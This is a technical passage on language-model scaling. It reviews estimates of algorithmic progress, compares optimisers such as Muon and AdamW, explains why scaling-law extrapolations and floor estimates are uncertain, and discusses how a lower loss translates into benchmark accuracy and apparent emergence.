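Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over the period studied, halving every 8 months would reduce the compute needed roughly 22,000-fold. The total reduction is very uncertain, since halving every 14 months would give about 300-fold and halving every 5 months about 9 million-fold.

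The method uses publication dates and doesn't isolate individual algorithms. Because the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year, newer algorithms appear mostly in larger models. If an algorithm's gain grows with compute, the fit wrongly attributes that growth to the passage of time. Whitfill argues in a 2025 note that correlations between compute and measured efficiency bias the estimate, and that correcting for them might reduce it about tenfold.

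### Testing the changes separately and together

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the individual changes behind the 22,000-fold figure. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

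| Change | Separate gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

They then approximated an early transformer by reversing four changes at once: the position encoding, the activation function, the learning-rate schedule, and the type and placement of the rescaling. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33 times. From an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the modern transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Nearly all of that shortfall comes from the same four changes.

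Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components of a modern model suit each other. An old component does more damage in a modern design than it did in the old one, so testing each change separately exaggerates its importance. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, however, because when they compared individual training curves instead of fitted ones, the four changes together gave a 2.7-fold gain, much closer to the prediction.

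Either way, the total is far below 22,000-fold. Even multiplying the 7.9-fold gain by published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenisers gives only about 76-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

To see whether scale could explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted the remaining loss to a power law in compute. The exponent was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for early transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

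To reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 2.5 nats it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The changes made to transformers since 2017 had almost no effect on the exponent, and neither did switching from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW.

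They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They also included the gain from switching from Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's, a gain that also depends on scale, and a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, taken from the literature.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
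| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

(The factors multiply, so only their logarithms can be divided into shares.)

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 6.5 times this total. Better data, better tokenisers, many small improvements or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

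The total depends on extrapolating far beyond the tested range. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's size. The largest transformer run used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. They acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grew within the tested range is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

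The measured rate of progress also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over dense transformers. Measurements by Tian and colleagues suggest that the advantage over dense transformers also grows, but much more slowly. A developer who already uses transformers should therefore compare a new method with their current one, because the historical rate mostly reflects the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which they have already made.

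### New optimisers against AdamW

Optimisers provide the best recent test of whether gains persist, because several groups have compared the same ones across model sizes. AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats a layer's weight matrix as a whole. Each update to the matrix combines many independent directions, some far stronger than others, and Muon makes them about equally strong before applying the update. SOAP and Shampoo use the matrix structure in other ways.

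Early reports were very favourable. In a typical result, from *Muon* (2025), the Muon optimiser reached any given loss with 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute, and its advantage grew slightly with model size. But that comparison scaled Muon's updates to match AdamW's so that both could use the same settings, and settings that suit one optimiser can be poor for another.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared the AdamW optimizer with ten alternatives, tuning each separately. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. To match the best alternatives, AdamW would have needed about 1.4 times as many tokens on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as many on the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, Muon, one of the alternatives,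 averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks and AdamW averaged 67.15%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Poor tuning explains many of the larger claimed gains. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double efficiency only because the baseline was badly tuned. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse as the learning rate fell, so comparisons partway through training can be misleading.

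The decline with size may itself be a tuning problem. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned each optimiser on a 190-million-parameter model and used explicit rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay for larger ones. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4-fold up to 1.4 billion parameters with these rules, but the speed-up quickly disappeared when the settings stayed the same at every size. When Muon's settings were adjusted by rules that work well for AdamW, its speed-up was less than 1.1-fold at the largest size. Qiu and colleagues also tried doubling and halving the settings their own rules gave for the larger models, and neither change improved the results.

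Results from 2026 point in both directions:

- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found nearly the same exponent for AdamW, Muon and a Muon variant. At a fixed loss, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute than AdamW and the variant 2.01 times less. The fits assumed no irreducible loss, which could hide a slow change in the gain.
- *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that Muon's advantage shrank between 45 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The paper's own optimiser, ADANA, had a gain that grew to about 40% with one setting for its momentum and shrank with another. The batches had only 65,536 tokens, though, and matrix-based optimisers tend to do better with larger batches.
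- Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured about 1.1-fold for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. Keeping the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update fixed raised this to between 1.2-fold and 1.3-fold, and the gain grew with longer training.

The last of these papers also compared the modified Muon with AdamW at 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, where Muon's loss was 0.04 nats lower. AdamW would need about twice as many tokens to make up that difference, according to the refitted Chinchilla equation. This gain is surprisingly large compared with the one at 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so part of the difference may come from how well each run was tuned.

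The evidence supports a gain from Muon at around a billion parameters, probably between 1.1-fold and 1.5-fold, but doesn't establish what the gain would be at 70 billion. The table shows three possibilities for the main example, all starting from a measured gain of 1.4-fold at 130 million parameters, with the saving divided equally between parameters and tokens.

| Assumption | Gain at 70 billion parameters | Change in loss (nats) |
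|---|---|---|
| The gain stays at 1.4-fold | 1.40 | −0.009 |
| It falls to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters, then holds | 1.10 | −0.003 |
| It keeps falling at the same rate | 0.71 | +0.010 |

In the last row the advantage disappears at about 3 billion parameters.

A method that needs fewer tokens or operations can also fail to save time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) gave Muon and AdamW the same tuning budget on language models with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters. Muon did better for the same amount of text, but AdamW's average loss over the run was 3% to 7% lower for the same training time. Muon's update took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW's. The experiments used a basic implementation on a single processor, and Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced Muon's extra time per step to under 10%, so this ranking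 may not hold for large, well-optimised runs.

### How to test for a trend

Fitting a separate scaling law to each method and comparing the exponents is unreliable. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, using more than 250 runs with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon's fitted exponents were lower than AdamW's (0.40 versus 0.49 for parameters, 0.27 versus 0.38 for data), but so was its loss floor (1.90 versus 2.11 nats). The lower exponents suggest that Muon falls behind with scale, while the lower floor suggests that it eventually wins. The data support neither conclusion, because a change in one fitted coefficient can offset a change in another.

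Volkova and colleagues instead fit the equation to AdamW and give each other optimiser just two multipliers, one for effective parameters and one for effective data:

L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β.

Using the same exponents and floor for all the optimisers makes the fit much more stable and is a good way to summarise a gain. But it also largely assumes that the gain is constant, so the fit can't be used to test whether the gain persists at larger scale.

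A more direct test is to measure the compute-equivalent gain at three or more scales and plot it against compute on logarithmic axes. Two scales aren't enough to show whether the trend bends, because two points always lie on a straight line. A level line means the multiplier is constant. If the line is tilted, its slope is γ′/γ − 1, where γ and γ′ are the old and new methods' exponents for reducible loss. This plot can reveal differences too small to see in separate fits. For example, a gain that falls by 7% with each tenfold increase in compute could come from exponents of 0.178 for the old method and 0.172 for the new one.

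The scales at which a developer measures the gain should be far apart. Suppose a developer measures it at three evenly spaced scales, each with a standard error of 5%, and extends the line to a thousand times the largest budget. The predicted gain has a standard error of about 15% if the measurements span a hundredfold range of compute, and about 25% if they span only a tenfold range. Both figures assume that the line stays straight and that the developer tuned both methods equally well at every scale. Tuning matters because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, a 2% error in the total loss can change the estimated compute by 40%.

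The developer should also measure all the planned changes together, because their gains may overlap. In the main example, multiplying a sevenfold gain from experts, a twofold gain from ideal 8-bit training and a 1.4-fold gain from Muon gives almost 20-fold, which would lower the loss by 0.064 nats. If the gains overlapped as much as those Gundlach and colleagues measured, the combined gain would be about sevenfold and the loss would fall by 0.046 nats, no more than with the experts alone.

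## How uncertain the predicted loss is

The main example depends on a long extrapolation. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 45 times as much compute as the largest runs behind the refitted Chinchilla equation, and a model with ten times its compute needs 450 times as much. When extrapolating this far, small errors in the measured losses or the fitted floor can change the forecast by as much as the gain a developer wants to predict.

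### Errors at the ends of the line

A forecast extends the straight line that the reducible loss forms against compute on logarithmic axes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula for a fitted line to work out how much an error in one run affects the forecast. For K runs, the error is multiplied by

h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū)/S.

Here u is the logarithm of a run's compute, u* is the logarithm of the target's compute, ū is the average of u over all the runs, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each run's u and ū.

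Suppose a developer has four runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The table shows how the forecast of the reducible loss changes if one run's reducible loss is 1% too high.

| Run with the error | Forecast at 10²² FLOP | Forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0 | −0.2% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | +0.5% | +0.7% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | +1.0% | +1.6% |

Errors in the smallest and largest runs affect the forecast most because they change the line's slope the most. If the smallest run's loss is too high, the line is too steep and the forecast too low, while the same error in the largest run makes the line too flat and the forecast too high. With independent errors of 1% in all four runs, the forecast has a standard error of 1.2% at 10²² FLOP and 2.1% at 10²⁴.

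These percentages refer to the reducible loss, the part that scaling can lower. In the refit, the reducible loss at 10²¹ FLOP is about 0.5 nats out of a total of 2.3, so a 1% error in the total loss is an error of almost 5% in the reducible loss.

### An unknown floor

In practice, the developer has to estimate the floor from the same runs. To illustrate the uncertainty this adds, we take four perfectly measured runs on a curve with the refit's floor of 1.817 nats and an exponent of 0.178. We then assume a floor 0.1 nats too low or too high, fit the line again and extend it to 10²⁴ FLOP.

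| Assumed floor | Largest error on the four runs | Forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain from a further 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.717 | 0.013 nats | 1.911 | 0.060 |
| 1.817 (correct) | 0 | 1.960 | 0.048 |
| 1.917 | 0.019 nats | 2.015 | 0.036 |

With either wrong floor, the fitted curve matches every run to within about 0.5% of its total loss, an error easily mistaken for noise. But the forecast shifts by about 0.05 nats, roughly the improvement from using ten times the compute.

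Lourie and colleagues saw the same effect in real runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they fitted the equation to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely. The difference between two curves extrapolated far from the data therefore depends mostly on their poorly estimated floors.

### Poorly tuned small models

Small models are also hard to measure well because their loss depends heavily on training settings such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters using randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

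They then fitted scaling laws to the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 combinations at each of the smaller sizes. No law was visible with 4, and with 16 it was too noisy to estimate. It appeared clearly with 64, but predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also reduced the average squared error on the largest model by 98%. How they counted parameters made little difference.

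Poor tuning can only raise a run's loss above the best achievable value, so tuning errors don't average out. If they are largest in the smallest models, the fitted line will be too steep and the forecast too low. In the four-run example, a 5% excess in the smallest run's reducible loss lowers the forecast at 10²⁴ FLOP by 5.5%. If a developer saves money by barely tuning the largest runs, the forecast will be too high.

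The number of trials needed depends on how many independent combinations of settings affect the loss near its best value. Lourie and colleagues calculate that random search gets equally close to the best loss with about 14 trials if there is one such combination, 100 if there are two, and about 860 if there are three. In their experiments, the number of combinations fell towards one as models grew, so the smallest models need the most trials and the largest need only a few. They used this to plan how to divide a budget among model sizes, but have not yet tested the plan.

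### Bias from fitting parabolas

The fitting method can bias the answer even when the runs are accurate. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget method takes the lowest point of a fitted parabola as the best model size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this can give the wrong size even on artificial data without noise.

One cause is that the true curve isn't a parabola. If α and β differ, the curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, so the fitted parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. This error grows with the range of model sizes used in the fit. With Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents, a range from 1/16 to 16 times the best size makes the predicted number of tokens about 5% too low at 10²⁴ FLOP. If one exponent is three times the other, the prediction is 23% too low.

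A second cause is that nobody knows the best size in advance, so the tested sizes may lie mostly to one side of it. If the tested sizes are off-center by the same factor at every budget, the line of best sizes shifts. If the factor changes with the budget, the slope is wrong too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Testing a narrow range reduces the error from the first cause but increases the error from this one.

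Czech and colleagues applied the parabola method to published runs for Meta's Llama 3 models and extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the largest one. The resulting token count was about 60% too high compared with fitting the whole Chinchilla equation, and the model size was correspondingly too small. They estimate that this would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. When they extrapolated the Chinchilla runs to Chinchilla's own compute budget, the estimated waste was 37.9%, or 12.5% after they removed runs that failed their quality checks.

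The effect on loss is small because, with compute fixed, loss changes little near the optimal model size. Training the main example's model on 60% more tokens with the same compute would raise its predicted loss by only about 0.003 nats. The bias matters more for choosing the model's size than for estimating the gain.

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole equation directly. They simplify the search by using ordinary least squares, which gives the best E, A and B exactly for any given α and β. The computer then searches over two numbers instead of five. On noise-free data, this method recovered all five coefficients almost perfectly. Real data are noisy, though, so even a direct fit may not have a unique answer.

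### Different curves that fit equally well

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far forecasts can differ when the fits behind them are equally good. Mlodozeniec, at the University of Cambridge, and Frei, at Google DeepMind, used four published sets of runs:

| Set | Runs fitted | Largest compute (FLOP) | Target, 300 times larger (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²³ |
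| Llama 3 | 133 | 1 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Apple's DCLM models | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

For each set they fitted the Chinchilla equation in the standard way, starting an optimiser from 3,125 combinations of initial values and keeping the fit with the lowest error. They then looked for other coefficients that fitted the same runs at least as well, and kept the two fits that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute, assuming 20 tokens per parameter.

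The two extreme fits implied amounts of compute for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. These factors are so large partly because the exponents are small. In the main example, balanced growth lowers the loss by 0.059 nats with 14 times the compute and by 0.092 nats with 146 times. Both reductions are larger than the 0.053 nats expected from ten times the compute.

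Some of this range comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better optimisation would not remove all of it. Mlodozeniec and Frei also constructed ten noisy data points from two power laws joined in the middle, so that more than one simple curve would fit. Two fits had errors within 1% of the minimum, but their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. The data were designed to be ambiguous, so this is weak evidence of how large the difference would be for typical data.

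Their remedy is to report the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. To find that range without missing any, they use a method called branch and bound:

1. Rewrite the equation so that raising any coefficient can only raise the predicted losses of the fitted runs.
2. Divide the possible coefficients into boxes. For each run, the lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest prediction that any fit in the box can make.
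3. Calculate the smallest error that any fit in the box could have. For example, if every floor in a box is above 2 nats, every fit must miss a run with a loss of 1.9 by at least 0.1.
4. Discard boxes that cannot contain a good enough fit, split the others and repeat.

For a chosen target, the search then gives guaranteed limits on the predictions of all fits within a chosen tolerance of the best one. With three coefficients, each limit took less than a minute to compute. With five, a sufficiently tight search needed more compute than Mlodozeniec and Frei had, so they used an ordinary search to find the ranges for the four real sets. The full ranges are at least as wide as the ones they found. The method takes the equation and the measured losses as given, so it leaves out random variation between training runs and the chance that the equation is wrong.

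Long extrapolations can still succeed. The page for Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one of the smaller Delphi models, describes a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers registered the forecast in advance, and the final loss was within 0.2% of it, although the largest run in their fit used only about 1/300 of the compute. In the main example, 0.2% would be 0.004 nats, less than a tenth of the gain from ten times the compute. This is strong evidence that a careful procedure can work, but one success can't show how often it does. The Delphi runs are also one of the four sets in which other, equally good fits gave very different forecasts.

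### How sensitive the main example is

A simple test is to repeat the calculation with Hoffmann and colleagues' original, unrounded coefficients. All the figures below are in nats.

| | Refitted coefficients | Original coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.693 |
| Parameter term | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| Data term | 0.075 | 0.142 |
| Loss of the 70-billion-parameter model | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| Gain from 10× parameters, same tokens | 0.045 | 0.046 |
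| Gain from √10× parameters and √10× tokens | 0.053 | 0.067 |

The gain from adding only parameters hardly changes. Adding parameters leaves the floor and the data term the same, so they cancel and the gain depends only on A and α. Besiroglu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two fits in either coefficient. If the parameter term's value at a billion parameters is held fixed, changing α by its standard error of 0.02 in either direction keeps the gain between 0.043 and 0.047 nats.

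Balanced growth also depends on the data term, which is nearly twice as large with the original coefficients. The two fits differ significantly in both the floor and β, but the differences largely cancel over the fitted runs. The floor and the data term add up to 2.275 nats in both fits at 10 billion tokens, but at 1.4 trillion tokens they add up to 1.836 in the original fit and 1.892 in the other. In the original fit, more of the remaining loss comes from limited data and less from the floor, so the predicted gain from new text is larger. *Neural Scaling Universality* follows the same pattern, with a floor of 1.76 and a gain of 0.060.

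The original coefficients fit the runs less well, so the range from 0.053 to 0.067 is a rough check rather than a confidence interval. Both fits also assume that parameters and data don't interact, and both could overstate the gain at 2 tokens per parameter. The gain's equivalent in compute is less stable than the gain itself. Using ten times the parameters matches balanced growth with 6.65 times the compute under the refit, but only about 4.4 times under the original coefficients.

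### Comparing two methods near the data

A developer choosing between an old and a new training method can avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing them at sizes where both have been trained. Suppose the new method lowers the loss by 0.02 nats at 10²¹ FLOP in the four-run example. With assumed floors of 1.717, 1.817 and 1.917 nats, the old method would need 1.24, 1.26 and 1.30 times as much compute, respectively, to match it (the compute-equivalent gain). The assumed floor has little effect because it barely changes the slope of the fitted curve near the data.

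Lourie and colleagues used this approach to compare transformers that rescale each layer's inputs with transformers that rescale after each layer. Rescaling the inputs gave better results over the tested sizes, up to 134 million parameters. Rescaling after each layer appeared to do better eventually, at untested sizes, when the two fits had separate floors, but not when they shared one. Lourie and colleagues relied on the comparison near the tested sizes and on their finding that rescaling after each layer was harder to tune.

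### Setting limits on a forecast

1. Tune every model size separately, and repeat the smallest and largest runs with different random seeds, since errors there have the greatest effect.
2. Leave the largest runs out of the first fit and predict their losses. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, suggest checking whether the errors show a trend, which would mean that the slope or floor is changing. If the prediction holds up, refit with all the runs.
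3. Calculate the gain from many fits instead of one. Vary the initial values, the floor and the form of the equation, and keep every fit that is nearly as good as the best. To include noise in the runs, resample them at random and refit, as Besiroglu and colleagues did 4,000 times. Calculate the gain separately for each fit, because errors in the coefficients offset each other.
4. Report the lowest and highest gain along with the central estimate. If the range includes zero, the runs can't show that the larger model or new method is worth its cost.
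5. Compare old and new methods on matched runs, with the same text, vocabulary, number of tokens and tuning effort. Use the same floor for both unless the data clearly require different ones.
6. Extrapolate no further, as a multiple of compute, than the test on the held-out runs did. If the target is further away, train an intermediate model first. In the four-run example, adding a run at 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the target's compute, reduces the standard error at 10²⁴ FLOP from 2.1% to 1.3%, and it also helps to pin down the floor.

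## From lower loss to better task performance

In the main example, ten times the compute with balanced growth lowers the loss by about 0.053 nats. Users care about whether the model answers a question or repairs a program, and the same drop in loss can improve performance a great deal on one task and hardly at all on another. Researchers usually predict task performance in two stages, first estimating how much probability a larger model will give to the correct answers in a test, and then how many questions it will get right.

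### The two stages

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for multiple-choice tests. One of these tests is HellaSwag, which gives the start of a short scene and four possible continuations. In one question, a woman with a bucket is trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. The program attaches each continuation to the scene and measures the model's loss on that continuation. The model gets the question right if the correct continuation has the lowest loss.

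The first stage predicts the task loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answers alone. Bhagia and colleagues divide it by the length of the answer in bytes so that the vocabulary matters less. They found that it follows an equation of the Chinchilla form, with its own five coefficients for each test:

L_task = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The second stage converts the task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

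accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L_task − L₀))).

Here b is the accuracy of guessing, a is how far accuracy can rise above guessing, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. When k is positive, accuracy rises as the loss falls.

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls because a question counts as right once the correct answer scores even slightly higher than every alternative. A weak model is far from that point on most questions, so a slightly lower loss changes few results. In the middle of the curve, many questions are close to that point, so the same reduction changes more results. Near the top, gains shrink again because few wrong answers remain.

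### One drop in loss, three tasks

Some researchers skip the task loss and use the ordinary pretraining loss in the second stage. The next table shows this approach for the main example with three invented tasks. All three have a steepness k of 15 and four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. They differ only in L₀, which is 2.20 nats for the easy task, 1.95 for the medium one and 1.75 for the hard one.

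| Task | Original model (1.974 nats) | 10× compute (1.921 nats) | 100× compute (1.886 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Medium | 55.8% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Hard | 27.5% | 30.4% | 33.6% |

The first tenfold increase adds almost 15 points on the medium task, but only 1.3 on the easy task and 2.8 on the hard one. The value of k was chosen so that the steepest part of the curve matches Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on MMLU, which was about 7 points for a predicted loss difference of 0.026 nats. The real difference in loss was probably larger, so real curves may be flatter and the gains smaller.

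Errors in the predicted loss cause errors in the predicted score. If the loss fell by 0.067 nats, as the original Chinchilla coefficients imply, the medium task would improve by 18 points instead of 15. The position of the curve affects the prediction even more, and a developer can find it only by testing models whose scores are already above chance.

Even a model at the loss floor of 1.817 nats would score only 45% on the hard task. That limit is an artefact of using the loss on general text, which averages over everything the model reads and predicts a specialised skill only roughly. Bhagia and colleagues suggest a task-specific loss as the safer default, although the loss on ordinary web text better predicted results on some of their tests.

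### Forecasts that worked

OpenAI published the best-known early forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures, but it also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The average result on these problems improved with scale, but results on individual problems did not always improve.

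*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-stage method for its largest Llama 3 model. The small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and the largest model used about 3,800 times as much as the biggest small run. To fit the upper part of the S-curve, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs but had different data and a different vocabulary. Meta describes the forecasts as accurate, but according to Bhagia and colleagues, it published an accuracy forecast for only one test, the ARC-Challenge set of science questions.

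Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used these models to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took 1% of the compute used to train the two target models combined.

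The predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models on MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests. Over all eight tests, the average error was about 4 points. That error is acceptable for the medium task above, but would hide the whole gain on the easy or the hard one. The predictions were worst on ARC-Challenge, where they were off by about 17% of the true accuracy.

A developer can anticipate some of these forecasting errors. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) of their largest ladder run. Tests with more variation tended to have larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the variation and the error in predicted accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. Small tests are a particular problem. OpenBookQA, one of the noisier tests, has only 500 questions.

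Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for leaving out the intermediate loss altogether. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fit

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Suppose a model has Q = 50% and α is 0.2 (an invented value). Ten times the compute then raises Q to 65%, and another ten times to 76%.

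They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and evaluated them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the equation to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of larger runs. The average error was 1.5 percentage points (2.0 in another of their tables), compared with 4.4 to 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the small runs better, but errors from the first stage grew in the second.

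Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy in a single step and missed by more than 30 points on average, but their test was much harder. Their 13-billion-parameter target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, whereas the largest held-out run of Krajewski and colleagues used only 6.7 times as much as the fitted runs. Krajewski and colleagues also dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. A direct equation therefore looks like a good choice for short extrapolations from models that already do reasonably well, but its accuracy over longer ones is unproven.

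*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed equation with a small network, trained to continue a model's accuracy curve from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. The method also worked on model families it had not been trained on, so it may help a developer who has few runs to fit.

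### Tasks that do not follow a curve

On many tasks, scores do not improve predictably as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against pretraining loss for 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or jumped suddenly.

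The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another collection of web text, when loss was measured on C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on program code.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in only one group's results, because the other group's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to appear.

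The 39% figure counts only tasks on which the score forms a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An S-shaped rise therefore counts as irregular, even though the two-stage method can represent one, so the figure does not give a general failure rate. The analysis also relies on existing runs from two projects, whose models may share flaws. Even so, it makes the successes look less general. Krajewski and colleagues studied popular benchmarks, most of them well suited to measuring progress, and they also report that some tests follow a trend only above a certain amount of compute.

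A predicted loss is most informative about task performance when the larger model is trained on the same mix of text as the smaller ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues cite later work in which models with equal pretraining loss had equal ability as long as they had learned from the same data, even if they differed in size, architecture or vocabulary. If the developer changes the mix, a lower loss may come with weaker skills in areas the new mix neglects. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on C4, the models still improved at general questions but did no better than chance at mathematics and code.

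### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

On some tasks, scores stay near zero through several increases in model size and then climb steeply, so the ability seems to appear all at once. Researchers call this emergence. It is a problem for forecasts because the jump can't be predicted from the small models' scores.

One explanation is the scoring rule. Suppose the correct answer to an arithmetic problem is ten tokens long and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

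| Chance for each token | Loss per token (nats) | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the score in the last column barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct token removes the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported cases of emergence were jumps of this kind.

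Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. If the probability a model assigns to the correct answer rises from 10% to 20% while the probability it assigns to a wrong answer rises from 15% to 25%, the model's loss on the correct answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61 nats, but it still gets the question wrong.

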